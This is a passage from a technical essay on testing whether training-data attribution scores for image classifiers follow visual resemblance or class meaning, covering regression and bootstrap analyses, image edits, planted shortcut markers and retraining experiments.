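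We would expect roughly this pattern from the last-layer formula for classes the network confuses with each other, but lookalikes that share an error on a third class are helpful. If half of the near images from other classes score +6 and half score −6, their signed average is 0 and their absolute average is 6. Reporting the share of helpful images in each group would reveal such a mixture.

Singla and colleagues tested a signed similarity score that follows the pattern in the last row by design. Its low linear datamodeling score suggests that this pattern alone is a poor predictor of retraining results, at least with those features.

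Absolute values also make noise look like influence. If an image's true score is 0 and the error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average absolute score is about 0.8. A group with noisier scores would therefore seem more influential. For methods that use random numbers, one can compute each score twice with independent random numbers, multiply the two results, and average these products over the group. The independent errors cancel out in this average, leaving the average squared true score.

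### A regression with all the pairs

A regression can use exact distances instead of just "near" and "far", and it can include several visual measures at once. For test image $i$ and training image $j$, a suitable form is

$$I_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \beta_V V_{ij} + \beta_C C_{ij} + \beta_{VC} V_{ij} C_{ij} + \beta_S S_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$I_{ij}$ is the influence score, $V_{ij}$ is visual similarity, and $C_{ij}$ is 1 if the classes match and 0 if they don't. $S_{ij}$ is WordNet similarity for images of different classes and 0 for images of the same class. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the influence score that the other terms don't explain.

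The term $a_i$ allows each test image its own average score, and $b_j$ does the same for each training image. We need $a_i$ because influence values are comparable only for the same test image and model, as the physics paper *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data* (2021) notes. In the earlier example, a mislabelled photograph had a gradient product of 5 with both a test lemon and a test truck. Its average is also 5, so $b_j$ accounts for both scores, leaving no evidence that the photograph resembles either test image.

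However, $a_i$ and $b_j$ only shift scores up or down, while gradient length multiplies the scores. An image with a long gradient may have large positive scores for some test images and large negative ones for others, with an average near zero. Gradient cosine and relative influence remove this effect by dividing by length.

The interaction changes the meaning of $\beta_V$. With $V = 1$ for near images and 0 for far ones, and the other terms left out, the harmful-lookalike pattern gives $\mu = -2$, $\beta_V = -4$, $\beta_C = 4$ and $\beta_{VC} = 8$. Here $\beta_V$ is the visual effect only among images of other classes, and the visual effect within the class is $-4 + 8 = 4$.

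A stricter version gives each pair of classes its own constant. The visual coefficient then comes only from comparisons such as one orange with another, so differences in meaning between classes can't affect it. This version can't estimate the effect of WordNet distance, because that distance is the same for every orange.

### Partial correlation

The partial correlation between influence and visual similarity is the correlation that remains after a linear fit has removed from both whatever semantic similarity predicts. In terms of the ordinary correlations, it is

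$$\rho_{IV\cdot S} = \frac{\rho_{IV} - \rho_{IS}\,\rho_{VS}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{IS}^2)(1-\rho_{VS}^2)}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that influence correlates with visual similarity at 0.30 and with semantic similarity at 0.40, and that the two kinds of similarity correlate with each other at 0.50. Controlling for the other kind, the partial correlation with influence is about 0.13 for visual similarity and 0.30 for semantic similarity, so much of the apparent visual effect came from its overlap with semantic similarity. In the brain-wave study *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations*, a late effect of category shrank but remained significant after the analysis controlled for its overlap with shape.

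*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how much adjusting for pixel similarity can matter. Cui and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same photographs, where a score of 1 means that the similarities between the photographs have the same pattern in both networks. The first layers of two networks with random noise added to their weights scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and its fine-tuned version, because images with similar pixels produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the part that pixel similarity predicted, the pair with added noise scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. One could adjust a table of influence scores in the same way.

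Poor measurement of appearance can create a false semantic effect. Suppose that influence depends only on true visual similarity, and that true visual similarity correlates with influence at 0.6 and with meaning at 0.5. Influence and meaning then correlate at $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, although meaning has no effect of its own. If a visual measure correlates with true visual similarity at only 0.5, controlling for that measure reduces the correlation between influence and meaning only from 0.30 to 0.24. This is a serious concern because the visual measures in Brust and Denzler's study show low agreement with one another. It helps to add visual measures one at a time. If the semantic effect keeps shrinking, the remainder may also be due to appearance.

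### Why 100,000 pairs are not 100,000 observations

The share of influential training images that belong to the test image's class can vary between test images. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) gives two CIFAR-10 examples from the same kind of network. For a test image of a bird, three of the five most influential training images were birds, while for an airplane all five were airplanes.

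An analysis of 100 test images and 1,000 training images has 100,000 pairs, but each test image appears in 1,000 of them. If one test image has unusually high scores, this affects all 1,000. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this problem for data such as film ratings, where each viewer rates many films and each film has many viewers. For a complete table with $R$ test images and $C$ training images, the variance of the average score is

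$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between test images, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between training images and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the remaining noise. If all three are 1, the standard error in this example is about 0.105. Treating the pairs as independent gives about 0.0055, which is 19 times too small. The term $a_i$ removes differences in the average score, but the size of the visual effect also varies between test images, and its average has the same problem.

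A simple way to estimate uncertainty in the average visual effect is to resample the test images. One computes the effect for each test image, then draws test images at random with replacement and averages their effects, repeating the draw thousands of times. The spread of these averages measures the uncertainty. This method treats the training set as fixed, so it suits a claim about one particular training set.

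To generalize to other training images as well as other test images, one can resample both, using Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that this method is valid in large samples for a class of estimators that includes regression coefficients. The variance formula in *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) is an alternative that needs no resampling and allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a member.

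The pigeonhole bootstrap somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, explain that resampling two factors together counts the noise three times. They correct for this by combining three estimates:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{test}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{train}}) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}.$$

Suppose that test images contribute 5 to the true variance, training images 3 and noise 1, for a total of 9. Resampling only test images gives $5 + 1 = 6$, resampling only training images gives $3 + 1 = 4$, and resampling both gives $5 + 3 + 3 = 11$. The corrected estimate is $2(6 + 4) - 11 = 9$.

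The number of classes matters more than the number of photographs when testing whether influence falls with WordNet distance. CIFAR-10 has only 45 pairs of different classes, so it can hardly support such a test. ImageNet has 499,500 such pairs.

### Reference points

Shuffling the scores shows how large an effect could arise by chance. Shuffling every score separately would break the link between pairs that share an image and make chance effects look too small. Shuffling whole images, for example by giving all of one orange's scores to another orange, avoids this. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* used 10,000 shuffles of whole images to test whether people's similarity judgements were related to brain activity. Shuffling only within classes leaves the class effect intact, so it tests the visual effect alone. Shuffling the classes'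 positions in the WordNet hierarchy while leaving the labels unchanged tests the effect of WordNet.

Measuring an effect in a network with random parameters shows how much of it arises without learning, and the class effect can be large even there. If an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the residual product is +0.90 for two images with the same label and −0.10 for two images with different labels. With non-negative features, the last layer therefore makes every training image of the test image's class helpful and every other image harmful. A trained network's class effect is evidence of learning only if it differs from this pattern. Because residuals shrink during training, each network's effects should be divided by the spread of its scores before the two networks are compared.

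One can also use pixel similarity as a reference point by analysing it as if it were an influence score. When Hanawa and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 by pixel similarity, the images they retrieved matched the predicted class more often than chance, so raw appearance alone can produce some class effect.

The analysis should also cover networks trained from several random seeds. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the resampling to three or more factors, so seeds can be one of them. But with only three to five seeds, reporting each seed's result separately is more informative.

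### What can still explain a visual effect?

Even if oranges with the test lemon's colours consistently have larger scores than other oranges after all these checks, colour may not be the cause. Those oranges may also share the lemon's lighting or outline, and the network may respond only to those features. More measures can rule out some alternatives, but finding the cause requires changing one feature while keeping the others fixed.

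The effect could also come from the attribution method. An inaccurate method that favours lookalikes could produce the same table as an accurate method applied to a classifier that relies on appearance. Repeating the analysis with datamodel weights, which come from retraining, could test this. It would require no new training, because weights fitted to 300,000 ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 are publicly available. If gradient cosine showed a much stronger visual effect than these weights for the same images and the same kind of network, the difference would probably come from the method, not the classifier.

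## Which changes to images, labels or training sets show the cause?

Removing training images and retraining gives the most direct answer but takes the most compute, so it helps to narrow down the possible causes first. Editing a test image requires no training, while relabelling a set of artificial images requires training two networks. Planting a shortcut requires training at least one network, but researchers then know the right answer before they compute any scores.

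### Edit the test image

Suppose an attribution method ranks training images of oranges as highly influential for a photograph of a lemon. Researchers can recolour the lemon, replace its background or repaint the photograph in another style, then recompute the classifier's probabilities and the influence scores. Changes in the probabilities show whether the classifier uses the edited feature, and changes in the scores show whether the attribution method responds to it.

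If a test image of a lemon is linked to training images of oranges by colour, turning the lemon green should change the attribution scores. If the background links them, only replacing the background should change the scores. If the outline links them, the scores should stay the same when the lemon is recoloured but change when repainting distorts the fruit's edges. If meaning matters apart from appearance, the scores should stay the same after any edit that still lets the classifier recognise a lemon.

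However, an edit that makes the classifier less confident changes nearly all the scores. In the earlier example, the test lemon's residual product with a training orange was $-0.12$. If recolouring lowers the probability of "lemon" from 0.70 to 0.30 and raises that of "orange" from 0.25 to 0.65, the product becomes $-0.30$. Every orange with that training residual is then 2.5 times as harmful, whatever its own colour. The ratio between the scores of two such oranges avoids this problem, because the residual product cancels out:

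$$\frac{I(\text{orange}_1)}{I(\text{orange}_2)} = \frac{h_{\text{test}}^\top h_1}{h_{\text{test}}^\top h_2}.$$

One can recolor the lemon in a photograph green and check whether yellowish oranges lose influence relative to reddish ones. The formula is exact only for last-layer gradient products, and the score must use the label "lemon" both before and after the edit. A control edit that keeps the lemon yellow, such as a slight blur, shows how much the ratio of the two groups' influence changes without recoloring.

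Aamir, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter (2023), in *Interpreting the decisions of CNNs via influence functions*, edited test images for VGG16, an older ImageNet network. They scored about 30,000 training images from ten classes against 200 test images, made up of 50 photographs in four versions each. The versions were the original, the object alone on white, the cut-out object with a texture from another class, and the cut-out object in the style of a famous painting. The table shows the average probability that the network gave the correct class, for the five classes they report. A dash means the network did not classify the images correctly.

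| Class | Original | White background | Painting style | Other texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 | – |
| Bird | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.29 | – |
| Bus | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.79 | – |
| Cat | 0.54 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Elephant | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – |

Removing the background made little difference except for bicycles, where the standard error for the originals was 0.23. A new texture always changed the prediction, usually to the class the texture came from, so the classifier labeled a bird with a zebra's texture as a zebra. But the texture transfer also distorted the outlines, so this doesn't show that texture alone changed the predictions.

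These results concern the classifier, and the influence scores are harder to interpret. Aamir and colleagues looked for the most influential training image only within the test object's original class. For the bird with a zebra's texture, this finds the most influential bird but doesn't show whether photographs of zebras moved up the ranking, which would be more useful to know. They compared different classes for bicycles, birds and buses, but only by averaging scores over whole classes. Their formula also gives positive scores to harmful images, meaning those that would raise the test loss if given more weight, yet they associate positive scores with correct predictions.

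The size of the scores is another concern. The average score for school buses was 1,830 with the original photographs, 12.5 with a white background and about a billion with the painted versions. A few extreme values or an unstable estimate of the inverse Hessian could explain this range.

Aamir and colleagues also computed a separate score for each of the network's 16 layers. Scores for the originals and the white-background versions followed similar patterns across layers. Scores for the painted versions varied most in the middle layers, while those for the textured versions peaked in the last layers. The study used only five photographs per class and version and involved no retraining, so these patterns are weak evidence about where a network stores texture or shape.

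### Mask the training image

Editing the training image can show which part of it gives it a high score. Bacha and George compute a map of the training image by taking the gradient of the gradient cosine with respect to its pixels $x$:

$$\text{map} = \nabla_x \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big).$$

A pixel has a large value in the map if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Averaging the map over many noisy copies of the image reduces the random speckle found in a single map. The map depends on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlighted the person for a test image labelled "person" and the dog for one labelled "dog".

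They checked the maps on CIFAR-10 with a small network trained on 90% of the training set. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 most helpful images from the other 10%. They kept only the pixels with the largest map values, filled in the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained for one step on the masked image. For comparison, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels. The table shows the average change in the test loss, where a negative number means the step helped.

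| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Pixels with the largest map values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highlighted pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, though, because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent when they come from only 50 test images. Random pixels are also a weak comparison if the highlighted ones form connected regions, because a connected region can keep an ear or a wheel intact, while scattered pixels break up every outline. A random patch of the same size and shape would be a fairer control.

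The loss also fell more with 10% of the highlighted pixels than with 30%, so the masking itself seems to have side effects. A single training step on a new image differs from retraining without an old one. The experiment supports using the maps to see which pixels the score depends on, but not to measure how those pixels shaped the trained network.

For the lemon and the orange, one could keep only the orange's peel, only its outline or only the tablecloth, and see which version still has the same effect on the lemon.

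### Relabel the same images

Photographs of lemons and oranges differ in many ways, but with artificial images researchers can vary colour and shape independently and choose which one is the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made such a set, Trifeature, in *What shapes feature representations?* It contains every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination at different positions and angles. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on balanced samples of these images to name the shape, texture or colour.

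Their study examines what networks represent and doesn't include influence scores, but the same design would work for attribution. One would train two networks on the same images from the same starting parameters, one on shape and the other on colour, and score the same pairs of training and test images in both. For a test image of a yellow triangle, the training images fall into four groups.

| Training image | In the network trained on shape | In the network trained on colour |
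|---|---|---|
| Yellow triangle | Same class | Same class |
| Blue triangle | Same class | Other class, same shape |
| Yellow circle | Other class, same colour | Same class |
| Blue circle | Other class | Other class |

Suppose two networks are trained on the same images of coloured shapes, one to classify shape and the other to classify colour. When the test image is a yellow triangle, an attribution score that reflects the task should rank blue triangles above yellow circles in the shape network and below them in the colour network. A score that depends only on appearance would be the same in both networks.

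However, this reversal can occur even in an untrained network, because changing the labels changes the residuals, and the last-layer gradient product then favours images that share the test image's label. Comparing images with the same label is more informative. In the shape network, the residuals give yellow triangles no general advantage over blue ones, so a consistent difference between their scores must come mainly from colour.

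Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a linear classifier could identify each feature from a network's activations. Training a network to name one feature made that feature easier to identify and the others harder, though the classifier still identified the others well above chance. Colour was the easiest feature to identify even before training, with perfect accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet.

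A higher score for yellow triangles would not prove that the shape network uses colour, or that the score is wrong. Suppose the last layer receives a shape feature, which is $+1$ for a triangle and $-1$ for a circle, and a colour feature, which is $+1$ for yellow and $-1$ for blue. A yellow test triangle has features $(1, 1)$. Its feature product is 2 with a yellow training triangle and 0 with a blue one, even if the classifier gives colour no weight.

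Attribution can correctly show that influence follows colour even when the classifier's predictions don't depend on colour. Yellow triangles in the training set push the classifier to associate yellow with triangles, while yellow circles push it to associate yellow with circles. In a balanced training set, these effects cancel out. Removing only the yellow triangles would make the classifier start to treat yellow as evidence against "triangle". Editing test images cannot reveal this influence.

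The two networks' scores also need rescaling before they are compared. Colour is probably easier to learn, so the colour network would have smaller losses and gradients. Gradient cosine removes this difference in scale.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which colour and shape always agreed, so either one predicted the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly identifiable, but at some layers shape was harder to identify than in an untrained network. An easy cue can therefore displace a harder one even when both predict the label equally well.

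### Plant a shortcut

Networks tend to rely on easy cues, so researchers can plant a shortcut to create a test case with a known answer. They add a marker, such as a coloured square, to some training images of one class, train a network, and then add the marker to test images of other classes. If the network assigns these test images to the marked class, a good attribution method should trace the error to the marked training images, even though the marker may be all they have in common with the test images.

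It is important to check that the network really uses the marker. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take images that the network does not assign to the marked class $j$, add the marker and calculate

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{prediction with marker} = j \mid \text{prediction without marker} \neq j).$$

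They treat a score above 0.85 as evidence that the network relies on the marker, and a score below 0.1 for every marker and class as evidence that it does not. A network of the second type is a useful control. If marked images still rank first for that network, the method may be responding only to the marker's appearance, although confirming this would require removing images.

Yolcu and colleagues planted a marker in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and counted how often the top-ranked training image contained it. They used only test images that the model misclassified because of the marker, and computed attributions for the predicted class. In the table, gradient similarity uses gradients of class scores instead of the loss, and divides by the length of the training image's gradient.

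| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.977 | not run |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 0.947 | 0.500 |
| DualView | 0.758 | 0.430 |
| Influence function, last layer | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Chance | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Only 72 test images qualified on CIFAR-10, because the marker usually didn't change the network's prediction, so the smaller differences in that column are uncertain. But the influence function never ranked a marked image first on either dataset. This is probably because the marker makes training images easy to classify, so their losses and gradients are small, and the influence function gives higher scores to images with large gradients.

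The influence function's scores for single images could still be right. About 3% of the training images had the marker, or about 1,800 in MNIST. Removing any one of them would leave the shortcut intact, but removing all of them should destroy it. The test therefore has a known answer only for the marked images as a group.

In one example, Bareeva and colleagues added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned ResNet-18. They score the whole ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the average of the precisions at the marked images' positions. If two marked images rank first and fourth, the precisions are $1/1$ and $2/4$, which average 0.75. quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* has a ready-made version with a white box on some handwritten zeros and a network that has learned the shortcut.

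Varying how many training images carry a marker gives a stronger test than training a single network. Bacha and George trained small networks on the dogs, ships and cars in CIFAR-10, adding a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the dogs. As the share rose, the networks mistook more ships with the square for dogs. In the maps of the most harmful training images, more of the most important pixels also fell inside the square. Visual similarity therefore caused influence across classes in this case, where the cause was known, although they examined only five ships at each of the 17 shares.

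Their other example is less convincing. They added a red square to training images of sheep, trained a network to tell sheep from cows, and examined an image of a sheep, without the square, that the network had misclassified as a cow. The most influential training images were of sheep with the square. If all the training sheep had the square, as the description suggests, any ranking that put sheep first would give this result. Only the maps, which highlighted the square, are evidence that it mattered.

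Real shortcuts are harder to find because nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the ranking of training images for a test image that contains the suspected cue. In their study, about 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable, using one of several kinds of explanation or none. Participants who had not been told about a possible shortcut failed to detect it with any explanation, including the training-image ranking. The ranking was also ineffective for participants who had been told.

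### From attribution to a tested feature

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, used attribution to find an unknown visual cue and then tested it by editing images. They compared two ways of training on the same data. For each one, they fitted datamodels to tens of thousands of networks. Each test image then has two lists of weights, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$, scaled to length 1. They subtracted from the first list whatever it had in common with the second:

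$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \mathrm{proj}_{\theta^{(2)}}\,\theta^{(1)}.$$

With two training images, weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$ under the first way of training and $(1, 0)$ under the second leave $(0, 0.8)$, so the second image matters only under the first way. Principal component analysis then finds patterns in these differences that many test images share. The researchers looked at the test images that best fitted a pattern and guessed what feature they had in common. They then added that feature to other test images and measured the effect over 500 networks of each kind.

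In one comparison, CIFAR-10 networks trained with a low learning rate and large batches were influenced by black-and-white training images from other classes when predicting black-and-white dogs, but networks trained with a high learning rate and small batches were not. Adding a small black-and-white patch to test images raised the probability of "dog" by 11 to 14 percentage points in the low-learning-rate networks and by 8 or 9 in the high-learning-rate networks.

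This may be the closest published evidence that images of other classes can matter because of a simple visual pattern. It is stronger than a gallery of top-ranked images because the weights come from retraining and an edit confirmed the cue. But Shah and colleagues added up absolute weights, so we can't tell whether the images from other classes helped or hurt. The patch also loosely resembled a dog's nose, so the edit could have tested nose shape as well as black-and-white texture. Since the patch had a clear effect in both kinds of network, the cue can matter even where those images had little influence.

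A second comparison used networks that distinguish land birds from water birds. In networks trained from scratch, training images with yellow objects in the background strongly influenced predictions for yellow land birds. Adding a yellow square raised the probability of "land bird" by about 10 percentage points in these networks but slightly lowered it in networks first trained on ImageNet. Whether influence follows colour can therefore depend on how a network was trained, even when the images and labels stay the same.

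The search takes a lot of compute because both comparisons use 50,000 networks for each way of training. For the birds, 5,000 networks gave similar weights, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. The final edits take much less compute, so one could also use them to test candidate cues from faster attribution methods.

### Remove lookalikes and retrain

To test whether lookalikes from other classes matter, one can remove them from the training set, retrain, and measure the change in the test image's margin, the log-odds of its correct class. This change needs a control because removing images also alters the class balance. For example, if the test image is a lemon and the lookalikes are 50 oranges, removing them could make "lemon" more likely for any yellow fruit because fewer oranges remain. The control is to remove 50 random oranges instead, or more generally a random group with the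 same number of images from each class.

A second pair of groups tests the effect of appearance within the class. One group contains lemons that look different from the test lemon, and the control group contains random lemons.

| Comparison | If appearance matters | If only class matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes from other classes against random images of those classes | The margin falls more without the lookalikes if they help, and rises more if they harm | No difference |
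| Different-looking images of the same class against random images of that class | The margin falls less without the different-looking images | No difference |

Researchers should choose the lookalikes with a visual measure that doesn't use the classifier, and match the groups on training loss where possible. The effects of helpful and harmful lookalikes can cancel out, so it is useful to group them by the sign of their influence scores and remove each group separately. Comparing the measured effects with the summed scores also tests the attribution method. Singla and colleagues removed only images from the test image's own class, so their results don't show whether attribution follows visual similarity or class.

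Chance variation between training runs is the main obstacle. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from the starting parameters and batch composition often overshadows the influence of a single training image. Pairs with a consistent influence exist but are rare. quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* cites this noise as a reason retraining is a difficult standard to use. Removing groups of images helps because it usually produces larger effects.

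Suppose the margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$, and the aim is to detect a difference of $\delta = 0.1$ between two groups. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of runs per group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} \approx 390.$$

The two comparisons have two groups each, so together they require about 1,570 networks for one test image. The margin difference to be detected is only 0.1, and lowering a margin from 2.0 to 1.9 reduces the correct class's probability only from about 0.88 to 0.87. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 98 runs per group, and a difference of 0.5 about 16.

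Averaging over test images can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but only if each retrained network provides results for many test images. If every test image needs its own retrained networks, spreading the same number of runs over more test images does not make the average more precise. A better design removes training images for 100 test images at once. The first run removes the lookalikes of half the test images and the matched random images of the other half. A second run swaps the two halves.

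Each test image then provides one difference between the two runs. A shift that affects all margins in a run equally cancels out, because it raises the differences for one half and lowers them for the other. If the remaining noise is independent between test images, the average difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

for one pair of runs. Four pairs, or eight networks, are then enough to detect an average effect of 0.1, compared with about 780 networks for a single test image.

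Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, provides some support for assuming independence, having found that repeated training runs make approximately independent errors on different test images. That result covers only whether predictions are right or wrong, so one would still need to check whether independence holds for margins. Two very similar test images could easily have correlated noise.

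The true effect will also differ between test images. If its standard deviation across images is 0.3, a sample of 100 test images adds a standard error of 0.03 that extra runs cannot reduce. A claim about test images in general would then require about 14 pairs of runs instead of four, or more test images.

Removing 50 training images for each of 100 test images at once also shrinks the training set in every run by up to 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. Both runs lose the same number, but an image removed for one test image may affect another. Choosing test images whose lookalikes don't overlap reduces this problem, and assigning them to the two halves at random prevents it from favouring either group.

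### Reading the results together

The table uses colour as the visual feature for the editing experiments, but the same reasoning applies to a background, a texture or the shape of a part.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion about the method | Conclusion about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recolouring the test image changes the prediction and the ranking, and removing colour-matched images has the predicted effect | Faithful in this case | Uses colour |
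| Recolouring changes the prediction but not the ranking | Probably misses the role of colour | Uses colour |
| Recolouring changes only the ranking, and removing colour-matched images has no more effect than matched random removal | Responds to colour without a matching effect on the classifier | No sign that it uses colour |
| Recolouring changes only the ranking, but removing colour-matched images has the predicted effect | Faithful in this case | Learns about colour from individual images, but these effects cancel out over the full training set |
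| Scores stay the same when the labels switch from shape to colour | Does not reflect the task | None |
| A planted marker changes predictions and removing all marked images stops this, but they rank low | Misses the effect of the group, though its scores for single images may be right | Uses the marker |
| Removing lookalikes from other classes has a larger effect than matched random removal, in the direction of their scores | Supported for these images | Learns from visual resemblance across classes |
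| Removing those lookalikes has a larger effect than matched random removal, but in the opposite direction to their scores | Wrong about their direction | Learns from visual resemblance across classes |
| Removing high-scoring lookalikes has no more effect than matched random removal, in an experiment large enough to detect one | Overstates their influence | Visual resemblance across classes matters little for these test images |
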